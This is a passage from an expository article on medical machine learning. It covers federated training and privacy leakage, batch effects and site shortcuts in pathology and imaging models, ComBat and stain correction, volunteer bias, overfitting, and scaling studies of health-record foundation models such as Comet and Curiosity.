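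Federated training was most useful when local data were scarce. With small local training sets, a network trained at the other two health systems generally outperformed one trained from scratch on local data. Local training caught up at roughly 3,000 patients, although the number varied by site and measure. A small or newly participating hospital could therefore start with the shared network and rely more on its own data as they accumulate.

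These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers had all three datasets in one place, so they could compare pooled and federated training but did not face the practical problems of a real network. Experts had already translated the records into CLIF. The three large academic health systems may also differ less from each other than dozens of community hospitals would.

### Problems that federation leaves open

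Federated learning does not join a patient's scattered records. If a man's diabetes is recorded at his family practice, his heart attack at the county hospital and his knee problem at the university hospital, a network trained across all three would treat him as three patients: one with only diabetes, one with only a heart attack and one with only a knee problem. For the network to learn how his diseases relate, the institutions would first have to link his records, then use a more complicated kind of federated training that combines different parts of one patient's data.

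The sites also have to agree on the meaning of every input before training starts. In the August 2026 study, the researchers built the vocabulary of 1,344 tokens and the cut-offs for test results from the Boston training data, then applied them at every site. If one hospital used a token for drugs ordered and another used it for drugs given, the server would average weights trained on different meanings of the same token. Central engineers would have trouble finding the cause because they cannot see the records.

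Keeping the records at each site does not guarantee privacy either, because parameters can reveal the data that shaped them. For example, a site might train a logistic regression with two inputs, age and lactate, and send the server the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter (the gradient) for one patient. The slope is (p − y) × input for each input's weight and p − y for the constant term, where p is the predicted probability of death and y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. If the model gave a risk of 0.3 to a 67-year-old who had a lactate of 3.8 and died, the slopes are −46.9, −2.66 and −0.7. Dividing the first two by the third gives 67 and 3.8, so anyone who receives the update can recover the patient's values exactly.

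Real updates combine many patients and many steps, which makes exact recovery much harder. An attacker might still find out whether a particular person was in the training data, especially someone with a rare disease. One defence is secure aggregation, in which the sites add random numbers that cancel out in the total, so the server can recover only the combined update. This does not prevent leaks from the finished network. Differential privacy limits how much any single patient can change the update and then adds noise. More noise gives better protection but lowers accuracy. The loss tends to be largest for diseases with few patients, where hospitals also have the most to gain from training together.

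## Laboratory batches and scanners in molecular and image data

Training across hospitals, whether on pooled records or through federated learning, also exposes a network to differences in their equipment. Two laboratories measuring the same tumour get slightly different numbers, as does one laboratory measuring it in two different weeks. A batch effect is a measured difference caused by when, where or how staff processed the samples. If it coincides with a diagnosis, it becomes a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to disease.

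### How processing changes the measurements

To measure gene activity, technicians extract RNA from a tissue sample, copy it with enzymes and count the copies with a sequencing machine. A new lot of enzyme or a longer wait before freezing the sample can change the readings for thousands of genes at once.

Pathology slides go through more steps, which Howard, Dolezal and colleagues describe in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (2021). Staff either freeze the tissue or preserve it in formalin and wax, and each method leaves its own artefacts. They stain a thin slice with haematoxylin (blue-purple) and eosin (pink), using formulas and staining times that vary between laboratories. Scanners also differ in calibration, resolution and compression.

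MRI scanners differ in make, magnet strength and settings, and brightness in an ordinary MRI image has no fixed unit. Batches of scans can differ even when the scanners and settings stay the same. Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, examined three such batches of brain scans from one Chinese centre and found that one formed a separate cluster.

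A deep network picks up these differences easily because they affect the whole image or the whole list of genes. A stronger stain darkens every pixel on a slide, whereas a small tumour changes only a few cells. The network can learn these differences without labels. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that pretraining on unlabelled images rewards a model for representing any recurring structure, whether technical or biological.

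### The ComBat correction

ComBat is the standard statistical correction. It dates from 2007, and researchers now use it for brain scans as well as gene data. It assumes that each measurement is a sum:

measured value = gene mean + covariate effects + batch shift + batch scale × noise

The covariates are known characteristics of the patient, such as age and sex. The batch shift and batch scale are specific to one gene in one batch. Once ComBat has estimated all the terms, it removes the two that belong to the batch:

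corrected value = (measured value − gene mean − covariate effects − batch shift) / batch scale + gene mean + covariate effects

Suppose a gene has a mean of 6 and no covariate effects, and one batch has a shift of 1.5 and a scale of 2. A measured value of 11.5 becomes (11.5 − 6 − 1.5) / 2 + 6 = 8.

The average for a single gene is unreliable in a batch of five samples. ComBat therefore pulls each gene's estimated shift and scale towards the typical values for all genes in that batch. It needs several samples per batch, so it cannot correct a single patient's sample from a new machine.

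### Mixed and separated batches

Whether any correction can work depends on how the study divided its participants among batches. In the example below, a laboratory measures one gene in cases (patients with the disease) and controls (people without it), and each batch contains equal numbers of both.

| | Average in controls | Average in cases |
|---|---|---|
| Batch A | 5 | 7 |
| Batch B | 8 | 10 |

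Cases are 2 units above controls in both batches, and batch B is 3 units above batch A in both groups. The two effects are separate, so ComBat can add 1.5 to batch A and subtract 1.5 from batch B. Controls then average 6.5 and cases 8.5 in both batches.

Now suppose the laboratory measured all controls in batch A, with an average of 5, and all cases in batch B, with an average of 7. The data show only that

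disease effect + batch effect = 2

The disease may account for all 2 units or for none. It could also raise the gene's level by 5 units while the batch lowers it by 3. More patients would not help. If an analyst runs ComBat without the diagnoses, it moves both averages to 6 and erases any disease signal. If the analyst includes diagnosis as a covariate, the equations have no unique solution because diagnosis and batch are the same variable.

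When diagnoses are partly imbalanced across batches, batch correction that ignores diagnosis removes part of the disease effect. Suppose the disease effect is 2, there is no batch effect, and cases make up 25% of batch A and 75% of an equally large batch B. Batch B's average is then 1 unit higher because it contains more cases. ComBat without diagnoses removes that difference, which shrinks the gap between cases and controls from 2 to 1.5. Including diagnosis as a covariate prevents this, but a new patient has no diagnosis yet. If developers correct a whole dataset this way before splitting it into training and test sets, the test patients' diagnoses also influence the inputs used to predict them.

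Tao and colleagues recreated both designs with real brain scans of people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They used SwiFT, a foundation model for scans of brain activity, to turn each person's scan into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the scan. A simple classifier then predicted the diagnosis or the site from the embedding.

| Data | Prediction | Accuracy |
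|---|---|---|
| Site 1, everyone | Diagnosis | 77% |
| Site 2, everyone | Diagnosis | 72% |
| Both sites, everyone | Diagnosis | 61% |
| Controls from site 1, patients from site 2 | Diagnosis | 100% |
| Controls from both sites | Site | 100% |

The perfect score in the fourth row says nothing about ADHD, because the classifier only has to recognize the site.

Tao and colleagues also applied ComBat to embeddings from nine sites. With embeddings from BrainLM, another brain model, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the site fell from 94% to 29%, but a non-linear classifier's fell only from 90% to 64%. ComBat adjusts each feature separately, so patterns that involve several features can remain. Linear classifiers' accuracy at predicting diagnosis stayed at about 66% with BrainLM and fell from about 71% to 61% with SwiFT, although the researchers describe diagnosis prediction as essentially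 unaffected.

### Many variables and few patients

Molecular studies often measure far more variables than they have patients, so some variables match the diagnosis by chance. Suppose a coin flip decided whether each of 20,000 genes was high or low in each patient. With five cases and five controls, a given gene would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being high in every case and low in every control, so about 20 genes would match all ten diagnoses. With ten cases and ten controls, a perfect match would be unlikely, but about 118 genes would be right for at least 16 of the 20 patients. In new patients, each of these genes would be right only half the time.

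A model with one weight for each of 20,000 genes can fit almost any set of diagnoses for 20 patients exactly. Researchers often miss this overfitting because they pick the 118 best genes using all 20 patients, and only then split the patients into training and test sets. The test patients helped choose the genes, so the model scores well on them even if no gene is related to the diagnosis. To avoid this, researchers must choose the genes using the training patients alone. They can also shuffle the diagnoses and repeat the whole analysis, and the accuracy should then fall to chance.

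These precautions do not protect against batch effects. Unlike chance correlations, which disappear in new patients, correlations caused by batch effects persist in test patients from the same batches.

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

The best-known demonstration of a shortcut in medical images is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). In it, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. Labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

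A convolutional network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images pooled from both hospitals. Its AUROC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the pooled score came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

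A second network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The network therefore did not need the metal markers that technicians place on patients to show left and right, which differed in style between hospitals.

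To test whether networks used this information, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the division of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
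| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better at the hospitals it was trained on and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern holds in both directions. Part of the original gap in pneumonia rates came from labelling, because the Mount Sinai labels counted cases where a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

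The same problem can occur inside one hospital. A network identified without error whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of the ward patients had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of the emergency patients.

Testing at another hospital also misses shortcuts that exist at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would perform well at any hospital but fail on the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

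### Site signatures in cancer slides

Howard and colleagues studied slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection with contributions from over 140 institutions. A network identified which institution a slide came from with an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A model given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so differences between patient populations explain little of the result.

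The researchers then measured how much these site signatures inflate other results. They trained networks to predict 58 features, such as tumour grade, mutations and survival, and tested them with two kinds of cross-validation. Standard cross-validation splits patients into three groups and tests on each in turn, so most institutions appear in both the training and the test data. Preserved-site cross-validation keeps all of an institution's patients in one group. An optimization program assigns institutions to groups so that each group has a similar share of patients with the feature.

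Of the 56 features that networks could predict under the standard method, 51 had a lower AUROC with preserved sites, and 20 were no longer detectable. The average drop was 0.069. Tumour grade, which pathologists also judge by eye, was mostly unaffected. In breast cancer, the AUROC for genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507. The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides with mostly African-ancestry patients. Networks tested the standard way wrongly assigned African ancestry to the university's European-ancestry patients more often.

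Preserved-site splitting gives a more realistic score, but the finished model may still rely on the site signatures. The split also needs enough institutions. Fewer institutions contributed colorectal cancer data, and some groups in that split differed markedly in how many patients had the feature.

Training on such a collection can strengthen the signature. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks of the same design on 8,579 TCGA slides. Features from the network trained on everyday photographs predicted a slide's institution with 70% accuracy, compared with more than 86% for features from the network trained to classify TCGA's cancer types.

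### Whether foundation models still encode the hospital

Pathology foundation models are large networks pretrained on many unlabelled slides. Other developers use the models' embeddings as inputs to small classifiers. Measurements since 2024 show that these models are still affected by which laboratory a slide came from, despite their wider training data.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on small image patches of five cancer types from five centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, and calculated

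robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

The index is the number of neighbours that share the cancer type divided by the number that share the centre, so 30 and 40 neighbours give an index of 0.75. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2, which means that more neighbours shared the cancer type than the centre. Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74, and a simple classifier could identify the centre from its embeddings with 99.3% accuracy.

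Grisi and colleagues tested 20 models in 2026 with a measure that covers every patch individually. It compares the average distance d_same to the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis from other hospitals with the average distance d_other to the five nearest patches with a different diagnosis from the same hospital:

margin = (d_other − d_same) / (d_other + d_same)

With distances of 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. A negative margin means the hospital outweighs the diagnosis. The table shows some results for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, where the diagnosis was either tumour or normal tissue.

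| Model | Accuracy, diagnosis | Accuracy, hospital | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 13% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.19 | 9% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.04 | 37% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B (everyday photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 35% |

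All 20 pathology models identified the hospital at least slightly better than DINOv2-B, which had no special training on slides. Pretraining on pathology images therefore improved tumour recognition but did not remove information about the hospital. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that, for brain MRI, even an untrained network preserves the site's signature.

The evidence for chest X-rays is less direct. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared which X-rays 18 public models treated as most alike. The models' agreement depended more on the source dataset and the viewing angle than on the medical findings.

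### How far this harms diagnosis

A model can encode which hospital an image came from without using that information to classify tissue. The hospital almost completely dominates Hibou-L's embeddings, yet they still separated tumour from normal tissue with 97% accuracy. The harm appears when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the data used to train the final classifier. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) had already linked lower accuracy to such imbalanced datasets.

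Grisi and colleagues deliberately created this situation by training simple classifiers on datasets in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly correlated. On prostate biopsies, four models that summarize whole slides each lost, on average across these datasets, between 6.5% and 24.5% of their above-chance performance. Among the 20 patch-level models, those with higher margins lost less. In 2026, BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped build the PathoROB benchmark for this problem, described a case in which a model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

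These tests exaggerate the overlap between hospital and diagnosis. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* by comparing two slides from the same tumour for each of 2,875 patients with colorectal cancer. A British laboratory prepared and scanned one slide, and a Norwegian laboratory prepared the other and scanned it on five machines. Classifiers built on eight foundation models then sorted every scan into a good or poor expected outcome. Two scans from the same patient received the same classification 90% to 93% of the time for six of the models, about 86% for Phikon-v2 and about 80% for Hibou-L. The two slides contain slightly different tissue, which may explain some of the disagreement, but a prognosis that changes with the scanner for even a few patients in a hundred is a problem for treatment decisions.

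### Normalizing and varying the images

Stain normalization adjusts each slide's colours to match a reference slide. A simple version works on each colour channel:

new value = (old value − slide mean) / slide spread × reference spread + reference mean

Stain normalization resembles ComBat without covariates and has the same weakness. A dense tumour contains more cell nuclei, which stain blue-purple, so its slide is bluer. Normalization removes part of this biological difference along with the differences between laboratories. It also leaves texture largely unchanged. In Howard and colleagues' study, networks still identified the institution with an average AUROC above 0.85 after every type of normalization tested, including conversion to greyscale.

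**Augmentation** changes the training images at random, for example by making them redder or darker, so that a network cannot rely on an exact shade. It also left most of the site effect in place. With heavy colour augmentation, 89% of predictable features still lost accuracy in preserved-site tests, compared with 91% without it. Howard and colleagues still recommend both methods because other studies found they improve accuracy on outside data. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to a foundation model with strong augmentation and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information.

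Models may learn more from real variation than from simulated variation. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours and found some of them fairly robust, particularly when the training set included a few slides with different stains. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), an earlier evaluation of 20 foundation models found that accuracy still dropped between centres even when stain normalization and batch correction were combined.

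### Training against the site signal

Another approach penalizes a network for keeping site information. In adversarial training, a second network tries to identify the site from the main network's internal features. The main network minimizes

diagnosis loss − λ × site loss

and so benefits when the second network fails. As with the penalties used for adapting a sepsis model to a new hospital, engineers have to tune λ. The method also needs site labels, and it cannot escape the problem of separated batches. If all cases come from one hospital, features that reveal the disease also reveal the hospital, and the penalty suppresses both. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, which removes site information from finished embeddings, notes that "site" includes the people each centre recruited as well as its scanner and settings.

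Scanning the same tissue several times avoids this confusion, because any difference between the scans must be technical. Henriksen and colleagues added two terms to the usual loss. The first makes the features of the same spot more similar across scanners and the features of different patients less similar. The second penalizes different predictions for the same tissue, so if two scans receive scores of 0.7 and 0.4, it adds (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09, multiplied by a weight.

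With these terms, agreement between a patient's scans rose above 95% for six of the eight foundation models. Accuracy sometimes improved too. For predicting whether colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the average AUROC with Virchow2 rose from 0.64 to 0.73. Weighting the terms too heavily lowered accuracy. The best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the model and the task, so developers need separate data to choose it.

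*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) applies the idea to the foundation models themselves. Its training data contain the same tissue samples stained with 13 protocols and imaged on seven scanners. For each patch, the model has to find the matching patch among 900 candidates, which all have the same combination of stain and scanner, different from that of the original patch. Recognizing the stain or scanner therefore does not help the model find the match.

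After this training, all seven models tested improved on PathoROB's version of the robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.84 and Virchow2 from 0.86 to 0.91. The researchers had used the same benchmark to decide when to stop training, so these gains may be somewhat overstated. The AUROC on 38 separate classification tasks also rose for every model, which is better evidence, but calibration got worse for several. The method also cannot correct differences that arise before staining, such as how long the tissue sat in formalin, because matching patches share them. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) took a similar approach with ten models, but neither its training objective nor its data had been disclosed by September 2026.

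### Balanced studies and volunteer cohorts

The most reliable remedy is to plan the batches before taking any measurements. Researchers can assign samples to batches at random, put cases and controls in every batch, and include the same reference sample each time to track drift. Developers working with existing data can balance it only by discarding patients. In the chest X-ray experiment, equalizing pneumonia rates closed the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana. But discarding patients leaves less training data and does not correct other differences between hospitals.

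Large research cohorts go further and measure everyone by one protocol. UK Biobank, which recruited about 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, scans participants on identical machines. This removes most differences between sites, but it also leaves a network trained only on these scans without examples from other types of scanner.

Such cohorts have a different weakness, volunteer bias, because people choose whether to join. Only about 5.5% of those invited to UK Biobank joined. Participants smoked less and lived in less deprived areas than the general population, and those in their early seventies died at about half the national rate. A model trained on their data will tend to predict risks that are too low for ordinary patients.

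Volunteering can also create associations that do not exist in the population. Suppose half of smokers and half of non-smokers have a family history of heart disease. When invited to join a cohort, 2% of smokers without a family history accept, compared with 6% of every other group. Of 1,000 invited smokers, 30 with a family history and 10 without would join, so 75% of the smokers in the cohort would have a family history, compared with 50% of the non-smokers. A network trained on the cohort would learn to associate smoking with a family history of heart disease.

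Researchers can give more weight to participants from under-represented groups until the cohort matches the census. This corrects only for characteristics recorded in both the cohort and the census. In this example, weighting by smoking would correct the number of smokers, but 75% of those smokers would still have a family history.

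## How much data a model needs

Several remedies for faulty data shrink the dataset. Balancing pneumonia rates between hospitals means discarding patients, and keeping only complete records can remove most of a hospital's patients. How much data developers can safely remove depends on the model's size, because a network with many parameters can memorize its training patients when there are few of them.

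### Overfitting

Suppose a hospital has records of 300 patients who had a certain operation, 15 of whom died. A network with 96,000 parameters can find a combination of entries that singles out each of the 15, such as a man of 67 who arrived on a Tuesday with a potassium result in the fourth decile. It then predicts every death in the training data, but a new patient who matches one of these combinations is not at unusual risk. This is the same overfitting that affects gene studies with few patients.

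Developers detect overfitting by setting some patients aside for validation. Early in training, the loss falls for both groups, but later it falls only for the training patients. In a hypothetical case, the training loss might fall from 0.17 after five passes through the data to 0.03 after twenty, while the validation loss rises from 0.18 to 0.30. Predicting a 5% risk for every patient would give a loss of 0.20, so after twenty passes the network does worse on the validation patients than that constant prediction.

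Gao and colleagues, who built the disease forecaster RAVEN, measured how overfitting depends on model size and the number of patients. They trained more than 80 models, with 0.69 million to 849 million parameters, on data from up to 901,769 patients of NYU Langone Health in New York. They trained each model for 10 to 20 passes through its data, until the validation loss stopped improving. For a given number of patients, the loss first fell as the models got larger and then rose. The best size was 47 million parameters with 10% to 50% of the patients and 144 million with all of them.

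Adding patients helped more than enlarging the model beyond 2.81 million parameters. Training on all the patients instead of 10% of them raised the average AUROC for seven diseases over five years from 0.723 to 0.752, using the best model size for each amount of data. With all the patients, increasing the model from 0.69 million to 2.81 million parameters raised the average from 0.706 to 0.748, but increasing it further to 144 million added only 0.004.

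### How a scaling study works

The RAVEN team could train each model for as long as it kept improving. Developers with more data usually run out of computation first, so they have to decide how to divide it between a larger model and more training tokens. They count computation C in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. For a model with N parameters that processes D tokens,

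C ≈ 6 × N × D

because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out the changes to the weights.

A common formula for the resulting loss is

loss = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because some events, such as a broken leg, can't be predicted from a patient's record. The second term is large if the model is too small, and the third is large if it has processed too few tokens. With C fixed, increasing N reduces D, so the second term shrinks while the third grows, and the total error is lowest at an intermediate N.

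A scaling study finds this point by experiment:

1. Researchers fix a computation budget and train models of several sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allows.
2. They plot the loss against the logarithm of N and fit a parabola. Its lowest point gives the optimal size N_opt and the matching token count D_opt.
3. They repeat this for other budgets and fit two power laws, N_opt = A × C^α and D_opt = B × C^β.

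Here is an invented example for a budget of 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 20 billion | 1.445 |
| 10 million | 10 billion | 1.405 |
| 20 million | 5 billion | 1.405 |
| 40 million | 2.5 billion | 1.445 |

The parabola through these points is lowest at about 14 million parameters and 7 billion tokens, or 500 tokens per parameter.

The exponents α and β determine how to divide additional computation between parameters (N) and tokens (D). They add up to about 1 because N × D has to grow in proportion to C. In terms of the loss formula, α = q/(p + q) and β = p/(p + q). If α and β are both 0.5, a hundred times the computation calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

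### Four studies of health records

*Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was the first such study of health records, and used MIMIC-IV. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) followed a month later, using population records. Its current version combines insurance data from Taiwan with records from several American states. Epic conducted the other two studies, for Comet and its successor Curiosity-0826-4B, both trained on Cosmos.

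| | Zhang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Waxler and colleagues (Comet) | Nagarathnam and colleagues (Curiosity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2025 | June 2025, later revised | August 2025 | November 2026 |
| Patients in the dataset | 268,000 | 5.8 million | 118 million | 191 million |
| Tokens in the dataset | 329 million | 9.5 billion | 151 billion | 321 billion |
| Largest model (parameters) | 982 million | 2.4 billion | 1 billion | 4.3 billion |
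| Exponent for model size, α | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Exponent for tokens, β | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| With 100 times the computation, parameters grow | 14-fold | 5-fold | 11-fold | 11-fold |
| and tokens grow | 8-fold | 24-fold | 11-fold | 10-fold |

Epic's exponents are close to the 0.49 and 0.51 that an earlier study found for ordinary text. The other two pairs of exponents differ from those values in opposite directions.

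### Why the estimates disagree

For MIMIC-IV, the most likely reason is a shortage of data. The training set had only about 267 million tokens, and the compute-optimal models had just 1 million to 9 million parameters, a narrow range for estimating an exponent. Zhang and colleagues also trained larger models until they began to overfit. The AUROC for hospital readmission within 30 days rose from 0.679 with 1 million parameters to 0.740 with 9 million and 0.742 with 28 million. Three models with 56 million to 256 million parameters scored between 0.739 and 0.747. According to the study's power law, a model with more than 28 million parameters needs over 10 billion tokens, at least 37 times as many as the training set had.

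The population study represents each diagnosis, drug or procedure as one token from a vocabulary of 225,568, whereas Comet splits codes into parts and needs a vocabulary of only 7,105. A model needs many examples of a token to learn what it means, and many of the 225,568 must be rare. This may be why Sun and colleagues found that most extra computation should go into training on more tokens, but they did not test this explanation.

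The exponents in the two Epic studies agree, but the optimal ratios of tokens to parameters differ. Waxler and colleagues estimated about 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for text, and fifteen months later Nagarathnam and colleagues estimated about 75. The exponents describe only how fast the optimal model size and token count grow. The ratio also depends on the constants A and B, which changed between the studies.

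Epic had changed several things at once. The new tokens include blood pressure, weight and finer groups for test results. The new program shuffles patients more thoroughly, instead of feeding them to the network in stored order, so each batch is more varied. The developers also tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step), the batch size and the ratio of the network's width to its depth.

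Poor tuning can shift the optimum if it hurts large models more than small ones. The Comet team used a fixed batch of 512 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens per weight update. With a budget of 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a 10-million-parameter model would get about 4,000 updates and a 100-million-parameter model about 400. If 400 updates are too few, the large model performs worse than it could, and the fitted optimum moves towards small models with many tokens. Nagarathnam and colleagues found that each change to the training recipe lowered the loss, but they did not measure how far each change moved the optimum.

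The figure of 1,000 was therefore not a fixed property of medical data. Waxler and colleagues noted that it closely matched the result from MIMIC-IV, but the two studies shared five researchers and much of their tokenization method, so the agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed. The population study also suggests that the figure varies, since its published model sizes and budgets imply only about 7 tokens per parameter at the smallest budget and 33 at the largest.

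The biggest Comet model processed 1.7 trillion tokens in about 12 passes through its training data. Under the revised ratio, the first stage of Curiosity's training used slightly less computation to train a model four times as large in about one pass. This required a long extrapolation, because the developers fitted the scaling law on training runs of 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and then applied it to one of 1.1 × 10²² FLOPs.

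How much data a model needs also varies with the type of medical data. For signals from bedside monitors, *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (2026) found that the optimal hours of recording grow faster than the optimal model size. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) cites a comparison in which electrocardiogram models with a few million parameters matched or beat much larger ones. In *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026), the pretraining loss kept falling as the models grew, but the best size for prediction varied from task to task. A lower pretraining loss therefore does not guarantee better predictions for a given disease.

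### The ten-samples rule against these figures

The 2017 rule of thumb from Miotto and colleagues calls for at least ten training samples per parameter but does not specify what counts as a sample. In the table, samples are first patients and then distinct training tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Patients per parameter | Distinct tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, where gains levelled off | 28 million | 0.008 | 9.5 |
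| Population records, largest | 2.4 billion | 0.002 | at most 4 |
| Comet, largest | 1 billion | 0.1 | 136 |
| Curiosity-0826-4B | 4.3 billion | 0.04 | 67 |

If each patient counts as one sample, every model was trained on too few patients to meet the rule, by a factor of about 100 or more. Comet predicts well, even though it would need 10 billion patients to meet the rule, more than the number of people alive. So if patients are the samples, the rule is wrong for models of this kind.

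Both Epic models easily meet the requirement if data is counted in tokens. On MIMIC-IV, the gains levelled off at almost exactly ten tokens per parameter, but this is probably a coincidence, because the population model had fewer than five tokens per parameter and still improved with size. On the American patients, its average AUROC over 11 diseases was 0.901 with 160 million parameters, 0.915 with 1 billion and 0.922 with 2.4 billion.

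The number of tokens in a set of health records is a poor measure of how much information they contain. A diabetes code that recurs at 40 visits counts as 40 tokens but adds little information after the first. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of how much a network will memorize, since early stopping limits that too. For a model trained on a single labelled outcome, the number of patients who had the outcome often matters more than the number of tokens or parameters.

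Developers of small image models ignore the rule of ten images per parameter. *A comprehensive review of methods based on deep learning*, which covers diabetic foot ulcers, repeats the rule but reports datasets of only 59 to 4,500 images. Under the rule, the largest of these would support a network with 450 parameters.

### Where scale helped and where task-specific models won

Waxler and colleagues compared Comet on 78 tasks with models that were each trained for a single task, on up to 5 million patient histories. The strongest of these models was usually XGBoost, which uses decision trees. Comet was not trained for any particular task, but its largest version matched or beat the best task-specific model on most tasks. For readmission within 30 days, it had an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best task-specific model.

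It performed worse on all eight outcomes for patients starting or changing treatment for high cholesterol. The table shows three of these outcomes and, for comparison, two for patients with type 2 diabetes.

| Outcome | Best task-specific model | Comet, 62 million parameters | Comet, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes: nerve damage within one year | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.914 |
| Diabetes: kidney disease worsens from stage 3 within one year | 0.774 | 0.748 | 0.796 |
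| High cholesterol: heart attack within one year | 0.855 | 0.772 | 0.809 |
| High cholesterol: stroke within three years | 0.879 | 0.799 | 0.837 |
| High cholesterol: heart failure within one year | 0.938 | 0.916 | 0.925 |

Larger models did better on all eight tests, but for high cholesterol the increase in size closed only about half of the gap. Waxler and colleagues could not explain this result. Curiosity's developers did not repeat these tests, so their work does not show whether an even larger model would catch up.

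On the repeated tasks, Curiosity, with 4.3 billion parameters, improved unevenly on Comet, with 1 billion. The AUROC for readmission rose from 0.772 to 0.799. The AUROC for first diagnoses of six diseases within two years changed little. For example, it rose from 0.891 to 0.902 for heart failure and fell from 0.782 to 0.769 for asthma. The average error in predicted haemoglobin A1c dropped from 1.07 to 0.73 percentage points, a gain one would expect from the finer groups for test results. Nagarathnam and colleagues did not separate the effect of size from that of the new tokens.

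Large pretrained models also outperform decision trees in other comparisons, though part of their advantage can come from richer input. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), two foundation models for health records predicted cancer better three years ahead than XGBoost did one year ahead. When the researchers gave XGBoost data on drugs, procedures and demographics as well as diagnoses, one of the two models no longer outperformed it. The other, MOTOR, still did for several cancers, including lung and pancreatic cancer.

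### Rare diseases

A dataset of a million patients can still be small for a rare disease. About 0.15% of the patients in RAVEN's five-year test developed pancreatic cancer. RAVEN's AUROC for it was 0.639, compared with 0.901 for prostate cancer. If a hospital flagged the 1% of patients with the highest scores, about one alert in 116 (0.86%) would be correct. That is nearly six times the rate expected by chance, but far too low for most uses.

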